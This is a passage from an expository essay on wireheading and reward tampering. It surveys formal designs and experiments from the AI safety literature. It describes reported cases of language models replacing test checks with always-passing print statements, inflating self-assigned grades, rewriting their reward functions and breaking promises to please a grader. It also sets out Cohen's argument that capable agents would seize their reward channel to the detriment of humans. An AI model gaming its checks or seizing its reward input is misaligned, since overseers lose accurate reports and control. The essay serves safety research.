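| $u_1$ (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent loses and forces its sensor to read 1. Only $u_2$ gives a loss a score of 1, so

$$C(u_2 \mid \text{loss}, 1) = \frac{\tfrac13 \cdot 1}{\tfrac23 \cdot 0 + \tfrac13 \cdot 1} = 1$$

The agent is now certain that its goal is $u_2$, which makes the loss worth 1. Playing honestly for the neutral position is worth 0 under both utility functions. The agent therefore prefers to lose and fake the reward, even though it initially thought a loss was twice as likely to be bad as good.

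It has to do both, because a reading of 1 in the neutral position would contradict both utility functions, and losing with an accurate sensor would be worth only $\tfrac23(-1) + \tfrac13(1) = -\tfrac13$.

This redirection differs in kind from the storeroom robot's. The chess player's goal is still about the board, and it really does lose the game. It has used the sensor to convince itself that its goal is to lose.

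### Why evidence alone changes nothing

The example is typical of this design. After the agent sees a reward $r$, every utility function it still considers possible gives the state a score of exactly $r$. Their average is therefore also $r$, whatever their probabilities:

$$\sum_u C(u \mid s,r)\,u(s) = r \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\,B(r \mid s)\,r$$

The right-hand side is the expected observed reward, which an ordinary reinforcement learner maximizes. The agent's designers have called the reward "evidence", but the agent will make the same choices as before.

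Everitt and Hutter expect a similar problem when an agent infers its goal by watching people act or by asking them what to do. The agent could manipulate what it sees or hears until the evidence favours an easy goal.

### The consistency constraint

Their remedy is to restrict which actions the agent may take. An action preserves consistency if, for every state it might lead to and every reward $r$,

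$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

The reading the agent expects from its sensor must match the score it thinks the state deserves. Losing with an accurate sensor passes this test, but losing with the sensor forced to 1 fails, because $B$ assigns probability 1 to a reading of 1, while $C$ assigns it 1/3.

The designer only needs to compare two sets of predictions, which is possible even if the model's internal workings are unreadable. They don't have to list the ways of tampering with a sensor or find the sensor in the agent's model.

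The main theorem follows in two steps. Under any permitted action, the agent's expected belief in each utility function after the reward equals its belief beforehand:

$$C(u)\sum_r \frac{B(r \mid s)}{C(r \mid s)}\,C(r \mid s,u) = C(u)\sum_r C(r \mid s,u) = C(u)$$

The terms $B(r \mid s)$ and $C(r \mid s)$ cancel because the constraint makes them equal. Putting this result into the formula for value gives

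$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The observed reward no longer appears in the formula for a plan's value, so the agent can't raise that value by choosing its evidence. It can still learn from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change how likely you think you are to find milk there, but seeing milk should. Tampering with the sensor is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

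With the constraint, the chess player prefers not to lose:

| Plan | Value without the constraint | Value with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | 0 |
| Loss, honest sensor | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Loss, sensor forced to 1 | 1 | Not permitted |

A simpler design would score every plan by the agent's present beliefs about its goal. Over several steps, this agent would have a reason to avoid learning, because if its beliefs changed, it would later pursue a different goal. The constrained agent has no such reason because it still scores plans by its future beliefs.

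Everitt and Hutter say the constraint permits two kinds of tampering in the chess example, a sensor stuck at 0 and one that swaps 1 and −1. This is correct for the neutral position, where the reading is 0 anyway, but in a lost game their own definition forbids both. The stuck sensor would certainly read 0, a score that neither utility function gives a loss, and the swapped sensor would read 1 with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3.

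If the two utility functions were equally likely, the swapped sensor would pass the test, and the agent would learn the opposite of the truth. But the agent would gain nothing by swapping, and the paper relies on the assumption that an agent tampers with its sensor only when it has a reason to.

### A test with twenty states

Everitt and Hutter also tried the design in a small simulation. It had 20 states, made by combining five inner states with four kinds of sensor: accurate, sign-reversing, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. The simulation used seven reward levels, from −3 to 3, and ten possible utility functions. An agent could go directly to any state.

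The ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. The constrained agent chose only permitted states, and under most settings all of these had accurate sensors.

The agent had to work out $C$ from $B$ before it could apply the constraint, and it did so using two states with sensors known to be honest. In the chess example, one such state would be enough. If the agent expects a loss with honest sensors to bring −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, these must also be the probabilities of $u_1$ and $u_2$. A neutral position with honest sensors would not help, because both utility functions assign 0 to that position.

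The simulation confirms that the algebra works when the agent already knows how each sensor affects the reward, but it doesn't test whether an agent could learn this.

### A utility function that no reward can refute

So far, both of the chess player's possible goals have concerned the board. Everitt and Hutter prove that if a utility function depends only on the inner state, then

$$V_u(a) = \sum_{\check s} B(\check s \mid a)\,u(\check s)$$

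The sensor's condition doesn't appear in this formula, so an agent with such a goal gains nothing by deluding itself. This is a simple formal version of the case for Hibbard's agents, whose goals are tied to variables in a learned model.

But the full state includes the sensor, so a utility function over states can also count the altered signal:

$$u^{\mathrm{RL}}(s) = d_s(u'(s))$$

Here $u'$ is whatever rule generates the inner reward. An agent with this goal gets the maximum utility by forcing its sensor to 1. This is the percept reading of the goal, expressed in terms of a world model. Defining a goal over modelled states instead of percepts therefore protects it only if the goal refers to the right part of the state.

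The agent can't learn from its rewards that $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$ is wrong. If $u'$ is the referee's own rule, then $u^{\mathrm{RL}}(s) = d_s(u^*(s))$, which is the definition of the observed reward, so $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$ predicts every reading exactly, whether or not anyone has tampered with the sensor.

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent gives $u_1$ a probability of 99% and $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$ a probability of 1%. As with the storeroom robot's record, 1,000 games with an accurate sensor leave the odds at 99 to 1. Then the sensor jams at 1 during a lost game. Under $u_1$, the true utility function, the reading should have been −1, so the agent rules out $u_1$ and becomes certain of $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$. If the agent allowed for occasional sensor errors, the shift would be smaller but would still favour $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$.

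Like the mistaken strawberry labels, false rewards are evidence for the percept reading, so only the prior can keep the agent from adopting it. The designer has to leave functions that fit this reading out of the agent's pool or give them very little weight. Everitt and Hutter think a low enough prior might keep the incentive to wirehead too weak to matter.

The jammed sensor also disables the constraint. Before the fault, $C$ assigned only a 1% probability to a reading of 1 in a lost game, so the agent wasn't permitted to force one. After the fault, $C$ correctly predicts what the sensor will show. Its predictions match $B$'s for every action, so the agent may force its sensor to 1 at any time. The constraint therefore depends heavily on the paper's assumption that sensors stay accurate unless the agent tampers with them, but real sensors do break on their own.

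Everitt and Hutter tentatively suggest limiting the damage with utility functions that add up contributions from many small parts of the modelled world. If the sensor takes up only a small part, tampering with it can change the total only slightly. This might suit a goal of having diamonds everywhere, but not a goal about one chessboard.

### What the 2016 design leaves open

The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward. Everitt and Hutter leave longer interactions, and how to make $B$ and $C$ consistent in practice, to later work. If designers begin with $C$, they have to specify how every possible sensor condition alters the reward. Anyone who could do that could tell the agent to maximize the inner reward instead. Beginning with $B$ looks more practical, but it requires some trusted states and a pool of utility functions that fits the agent's predictions. Everitt and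 Hutter don't establish how good the fit has to be.

Everitt and Hutter also list ontology identification as an open problem. Each utility function in the pool assigns values to the states of a particular model. When a better model splits "diamond" into stones and readings, the designer has to divide the goal's old prior probability between two versions of the goal, one for each.

### When the reward is already wrong

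The constraint removes a motive for tampering, but an agent can also go wrong because its rewards were false to begin with. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical household robot that gets the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. If any reward might be false, the robot has as much reason to suspect the reward for baking cakes as the one it gets in the shower.

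Without some limit on how rewards can be corrupted, every agent provably does badly in the worst case. For any true reward function, there is an opposite one that, with a suitable corruption, produces the same observations. An agent can't tell the two apart from experience, so if it does well in one case, it does badly in the other.

Even when the number of corrupt states is limited and good states are common and easy to reach, an agent that treats reward as evidence can still lose almost as much as possible. Its average loss per step can be $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 20 such states, the loss is 0.95 out of a possible 1. This happens because the agent can't tell which rewards are false, even though it has no desire to fake its reward.

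The agent does better if it can learn about a state's reward while in a different state. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower. If reports from at most $q$ states are false, a majority vote among more than $2q$ reports from different states gives the correct answer. With up to three unreliable states, seven reports are enough. One report from a state known to be safe would also be enough.

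Such reports can rule out the interpretation that the goal is to get a high reading in the shower, but not the broader one that the goal is to receive good reports from any source. The goal can therefore still be interpreted as being about percepts. The result also assumes that the agent can't corrupt more states itself, and the 2017 paper leaves open the case of an agent that builds a delusion box.

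An agent that can't cross-check its rewards may do better by choosing at random among the states whose observed reward is above some threshold. One experiment tested this in a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and up to four good tiles worth 0.9 each. With four good tiles, a standard learner averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.01, while the randomizing agent averaged a true reward of 0.77 at one threshold. With a single good tile, the same threshold gave an average true reward of only 0.05, so the method depends on good options outnumbering false ones.

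### When the agent can influence what it learns

By 2018, researchers were working on agents that learn from richer feedback than a single number. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes learning the reward function from interaction with the user. Everitt and Hutter (2018) point out that an agent might corrupt this feedback too. They imagine an AI system that runs a city and learns what residents want through a website. The system discovers that it can submit preferences itself, and soon uses the website to approve everything it does.

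In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues show that a condition much like the one in the 2016 theorem isn't sufficient once the agent acts over several steps. They call a learning process unriggable if the agent's actions can't change which goal it expects to end up with on average. Their example is another chess player, whose goal is for its own side to win. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, it can reverse its goal, so that it will want the other side to win.

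With or without the reversal, the agent has a 50% chance of wanting white to win and a 50% chance of wanting black to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the reversal, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the goal and the agent merely discovers them. The chess player's process fails this test because the agent's choice helps determine its goal. To build an uninfluenceable process, a designer must specify which goal goes with each possible environment. For the storeroom robot, this includes specifying whether "diamond" means the stone or the reading.

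In their 2021 work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues compare several agent designs in a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The agent can correct the mistake by visiting the user, and it can also change the reward function directly by stepping on certain tiles.

| How the agent scores its plans | What the best plan is |
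|---|---|
| By the rewards it will receive | Change the settings to reward both, then collect rocks and diamonds |
| By its current reward function, foreseeing how a correction would change its behaviour | Avoid the user and collect rocks |
| By its current reward function, ignoring that effect | Make no effort to avoid the user, and collect diamonds once corrected |
| By the user's true preferences, treating corrections as evidence | Visit the user as soon as possible, then collect diamonds |
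| By the reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, safe policy | Work out that the user would have chosen diamonds, then collect them |

The agent that treats corrections as evidence is the closest successor to the chess player. It has no reason to falsify the evidence, although it may want more evidence badly enough to interrogate the user. But it needs a rule for how likely each correction is, given what the user really wants. The agent never observes the user's true preferences directly, so it can't learn this rule from data and the designer has to supply it. If the rule ignores tampering, the agent will misread any corrections it has tampered with.

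The agent that considers what would have happened under a safe policy avoids this difficulty if it can learn how the user makes corrections. However, it may ignore a genuine correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy.

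## The number on the screen: testing whether reward comes from the world or the camera

Unlike the chess player, an ordinary reinforcement learner knows its goal, which is to get as much reward as it can, but it still has to work out where its reward comes from. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently capable learner will probably trace its reward to its own input channel and then try to control that channel.

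### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

Their example is an imaginary box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, and is always correct. A camera points at the box, software reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Because the box is always right, what follows can't be the result of designers measuring the wrong thing.

To plan, the agent needs to predict how its actions affect its reward, and it has two obvious hypotheses. Its reward equals the number on the box under the distal model, and the number the camera records under the proximal model. The names come from the problem of distal content, which the frog and the fly illustrate. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, so both models fit all of the agent's past rewards.

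Cohen and Hutter describe a test in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation). The agent holds a sheet of paper in front of the camera, showing a different number from the one on the box. If the box shows 0.6 and the paper shows 1, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, which rules out the distal model, so from then on it tries to control the camera's input.

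Other candidates are even closer to the agent, such as the signal in the wire after the software has read the digits. As in the strawberry agent's experiments, a test that separates two links in this chain will always favour the closer one.

### Why better modelling leads to the camera

The storeroom robot could not use a camera experiment to learn whether "diamond" meant the stone or the reading, because that depended on what its goal referred to. The agent with the box, however, has a factual question about what determines the number it receives, and the correct answer is the camera. If it kept believing the distal model, it would be wrong and would lose reward whenever something blocked the lens. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, therefore describe taking over the reward as "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to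 behave".

This agent's goal was about a percept from the start. The test changes only its belief about how to get that percept. Before the test, it might spend years improving the world, and anyone watching could easily conclude that it cared about the world.

The 2022 argument also covers agents that treat their observations as information about a goal they don't yet know. If people send such an agent a large reward because something in the world pleased them, it may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them. Cohen and colleagues point out that "no observation can refute that", as with the chess player's utility function that fits every reading. But here the people know what pleased them, so they know the conclusion is false. They can't prove it to the agent, because anything they tell it is another observation.

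An agent that infers its goal by watching people faces the same choice. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes an agent that studies recordings of human actions. It may decide that the people were trying to do themselves some good, or that they were trying to get human-like actions entered into its computer. In the second case, it should take over the computer and keep entering them.

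### The six assumptions

Cohen sets out the assumptions behind the argument in the same interview:

1. A very capable agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information when the information is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the distal model.
4. Testing the two models is cheap.
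5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently capable agent can beat people in a contest that it is possible to win.

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead to the conclusion that the agent tests the models and decides that its reward comes from the camera. Assumptions 5 and 6 lead to the further conclusion that this is a disaster for people. The agent could always use more energy to make the camera a little safer from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference.

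A weaker agent might discover the camera's role and still behave well, because tampering is a poor way to get reward if people would switch the agent off for it. So when an agent can't escape supervision, we can infer little from its good behaviour about whether it believes reward comes from the world or the camera.

A rough calculation shows how the assumptions about planning, bias and cost work together. Suppose the agent gives the proximal model a probability of $p$, honest work earns an average reward of $\bar r$ per step, and control of the camera would earn 1. If the agent cares about the next $T$ steps and the test costs $c$, the test is worth doing when

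$$p\,(1-\bar r)\,T > c$$

With $p = 0.01$, $\bar r = 0.6$ and a test that gives up 0.6 in reward, the agent should run the test if it cares about more than 150 steps. If $p$ is one in a billion, the threshold rises to 1.5 billion steps. Cohen makes the same point with an agent that shouldn't bother testing because it faces billion-to-one odds and cares only about its next five rewards.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption about bias, which doesn't hold for every agent. Cohen thinks it fails for a program that plays chess. "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler explanation than one that includes the Earth and a computer simulating the game, and the program would struggle to test the longer explanation by making chess moves. An agent that works in the physical world needs to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model adds little to what it already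 has to represent. A better world model can thus raise $p$ without any new evidence about the reward, which is the closest the argument comes to an ontology change.

To bias the agent towards the box, one of the interviewers suggests holding up false numbers during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. The designers need some signal for this, such as a button, but the proximal model can incorporate it by becoming "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button". Cohen thinks such complications might eventually make the proximal model too unwieldy for the agent to consider, and he would like to see research on this. But a single "unless" clause covers any number of examples, so showing the agent more of them wouldn't make the model any longer.

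The 2019 paper challenges a different assumption. Its agent works in a sealed room with a human operator and cares only about reward it receives before the operator opens the door, so power in the outside world would come too late to be useful. But Cohen accepts that the agent might manipulate the operator into rewarding false statements. The room limits the damage, but the agent still cares only about its reward.

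### An agent that plans for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that breaks the assumption about rational planning. It ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold, $\beta$. It then chooses the policy whose worst result among those models is best:

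$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of models the agent has kept, and $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the reward it expects from policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true, with later rewards weighted less.

The following figures apply this rule to the camera and are not from the paper. The agent can keep working or permanently cover the lens with a sheet marked 1.

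| Model | Probability | Average reward for working | Average reward for covering the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera determines reward, and nobody interferes | 60% | 0.6 | 1 |
| The box determines reward | 30% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| The camera determines reward, but people switch off an agent that covers it | 10% | 0.6 | 0 |

An ordinary agent averages over the models and covers the lens, because doing so is worth 0.75 on average. With $\beta = 0.8$, the pessimistic agent keeps the two most probable models, and the worst result of covering the lens is 0.5. With $\beta = 0.95$, it keeps all three, and the worst result is 0. In both cases, the pessimistic agent continues working.

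The pessimistic agent also declines to hold up the paper briefly as a test. It plans for the case where the box determines reward, and in that case the test takes some effort and gains nothing. The ordinary agent runs the test because it might learn a way to get more reward.

The threshold has to be high enough, though. Suppose a leaflet blows in front of the camera and the agent receives the number printed on it. This rules out the model in which the box determines reward, and the probability of the first model rises to about 86%. An agent with $\beta = 0.8$ now keeps only that model and covers the lens. An agent with $\beta = 0.95$ also keeps the model in which people switch it off, so it continues to work. Pessimism deters the second agent from covering the lens, but it doesn't give either agent a goal about the world.

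An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which could be a person. When the agent estimates that the mentor could do sufficiently better than its own worst case, it lets the mentor choose the action. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero.

Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event in a chosen complexity class, designers can set up the agent and its threshold so that the agent will very probably never be the first to cause it. The designers don't need to describe the event or even think of it. If nobody has ever covered the camera, the agent probably won't either. But the guarantee doesn't apply to events that have already happened, so it would lapse if the mentor ever covered the camera.

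This approach has considerable drawbacks. Nobody can run the agent as Cohen and Hutter define it, because it has to weigh an enormous set of world models. The theorem also doesn't distinguish good novelties from bad ones, so an agent cautious enough never to cover a camera may also avoid an unprecedented cure. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Cohen expects that his agent could still outperform its mentor by generalizing from what it has seen. He may be right, but the theorem guarantees only that the agent will eventually match the mentor.

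### Does training with reward produce an agent that wants reward?

The argument about the camera concerns an agent that plans to get reward. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes that training produces such agents. In the methods he discusses, the training algorithm uses reward to adjust a neural network, strengthening whatever computations led to the reward. If a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up, but the robot may never represent the reward.

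Turner argues that if this robot later learned that a button triggers its reward, it would have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and then the rubbish would stay on the floor. He accepts that AIXI would take control of its reward but doubts that trained networks work like AIXI.

Although training selects agents that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for everything that went along with reward in training, such as binning rubbish. Evolution selected people for how many descendants they left, but most people don't care very much about that.

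Cohen responded to the essay in an interview with Hear This Idea. He imagines an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be trying to do. The agent can interfere with this observation, whether or not we call it "reward". He also finds it implausible that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to.

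Cohen replies that evolution is slow and selects only on what actually happens. Sperm banks are too recent for it to have adapted people to them. A training algorithm with a good world model could test an agent on imagined situations of this kind and correct it in advance.

Cohen's video-game argument is persuasive for an agent that has to discover new goals as it works. It is weaker for a system that has finished training and no longer receives a score. Such a system could still look for evidence of its goal in what its users say, and Cohen suggests it might then try to control what its microphone picks up. But it would do this only if it valued hearing approval rather than what the approval was about, and Turner doubts that training would produce that value.

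The two positions are compatible, since Cohen describes what a reward maximizer would do and Turner asks whether training would produce one. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, cites Turner's essay to support the view that trained agents often don't adopt the reward function as their goal. He adds that a theory that could predict an agent's goals from its training would be an important advance.

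Even an agent that did care about its training might not care about reward the way Cohen describes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes systems that want reward in the current training episode from systems that want their developers to select and deploy them. The second kind might give up reward to get selected.

Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, when he thought agents would form other goals before they learned anything about reward. Language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that tampers with its reward for its own sake.

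### Models that grade themselves

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tested what happens when a model controls its own score. It used two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, solving one-digit arithmetic problems, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds.

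The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the models answered and received a reward based on an external measure of quality. In the second, they also graded their own answers, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, their reward was the grade they gave themselves.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while their measured quality stayed at about 0.05. With external rewards, reward and quality were both about 0.20. The self-assigned grades exceeded the true scores by about 0.92 on average, and by about 0.55 when the grades didn't affect reward, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the models that graded themselves for reward inflated their grades by only about 0.20.

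Mistral gave itself grades that were too high, but it still did the task, getting about 75% of the arithmetic problems right.

This is wireheading by the usual definition, but it doesn't settle the dispute between Cohen and Turner. Training reinforced writing high grades because high grades produced reward. A model could learn this habit without any concept of reward, just as Turner's robot could learn to pick up rubbish. The models also had no camera to discover, since the grade they wrote was the reward.

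*Satisfied, Not Solving* found a similar result in the agents with an internal need signal. When they had an action that relieved the need directly, they solved one task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the action. On another task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it. These agents also learned from experience that the action worked.

### Models that change how others score them

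Other experiments let language models interfere with a separate scoring process. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained models to write programs and let them edit the tests that scored those programs. The models learned to replace real checks with print statements that always passed. The researchers deliberately allowed this to study it, and they note that developers could ordinarily just block access to the tests.

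Tampering is less common in models not trained in such a setting. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as altering the functions that checked their work. The share of attempts in which a model took a shortcut ranged from 0% to 13.9%. Many of these shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, were reward hacking but not wireheading.

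A 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues tested whether lesser forms of cheating lead to tampering. They trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit, then gave the models a chance to rewrite their own reward function, which the models had never been trained to do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that the models rewrote it in under 1% of cases, and that further training against cheating reduced this rate but did not eliminate the behavior. The review adds that such an artificial series of tasks may not arise in ordinary training.

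*Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) comes closest to testing the case of the number on the screen. The researchers trained models in a simulated world where a display showed how much the model stood to gain. The models learned to pursue the displayed payoff at the expense of the real task, even in kinds of task they hadn't trained on. When the researchers rewrote the display, the models followed the new numbers. Models that had never seen the display stayed honest.

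Rewriting the display resembles holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera, except that the researchers made the change, not the models. The experiment shows which signal the models had learned to follow, but it doesn't show a model testing where its reward came from.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that some trained models seek high scores. A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the developers and grader agree, so the study distinguished them by changing what the models believed.

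They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. The opposite preferences mattered because, in earlier trials, models that learned what one party wanted often assumed that the others wanted it too.

The team then put each copy in a situation where it had to break a promise to a supervisor in order to finish a task. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training:

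| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Training had made the model much more responsive to what it believed the grader wanted, even when it believed its developers wanted the opposite. The model also increasingly sided with the grader across 14 coding tests about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Its choices between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

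As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They also found that training a model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results are evidence against the view that training with reward leaves a model indifferent to how it is scored. They only partly support Cohen, because the late version of o3 did what it thought the grader would reward but didn't try to take control of the grader in this test. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that pursues approval as an end from one that pursues it as a means to something else.

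Theirs is the only one of these experiments in which researchers deliberately changed part of a model's picture of the world and observed how it then behaved. But they changed a belief, not the concepts the model used to represent it. The team chose the grader, the user and the developer because they expected any capable model to represent the three separately already. A closer parallel with the storeroom robot would require training a model with a single concept for both doing the task and scoring well, then teaching it the difference.
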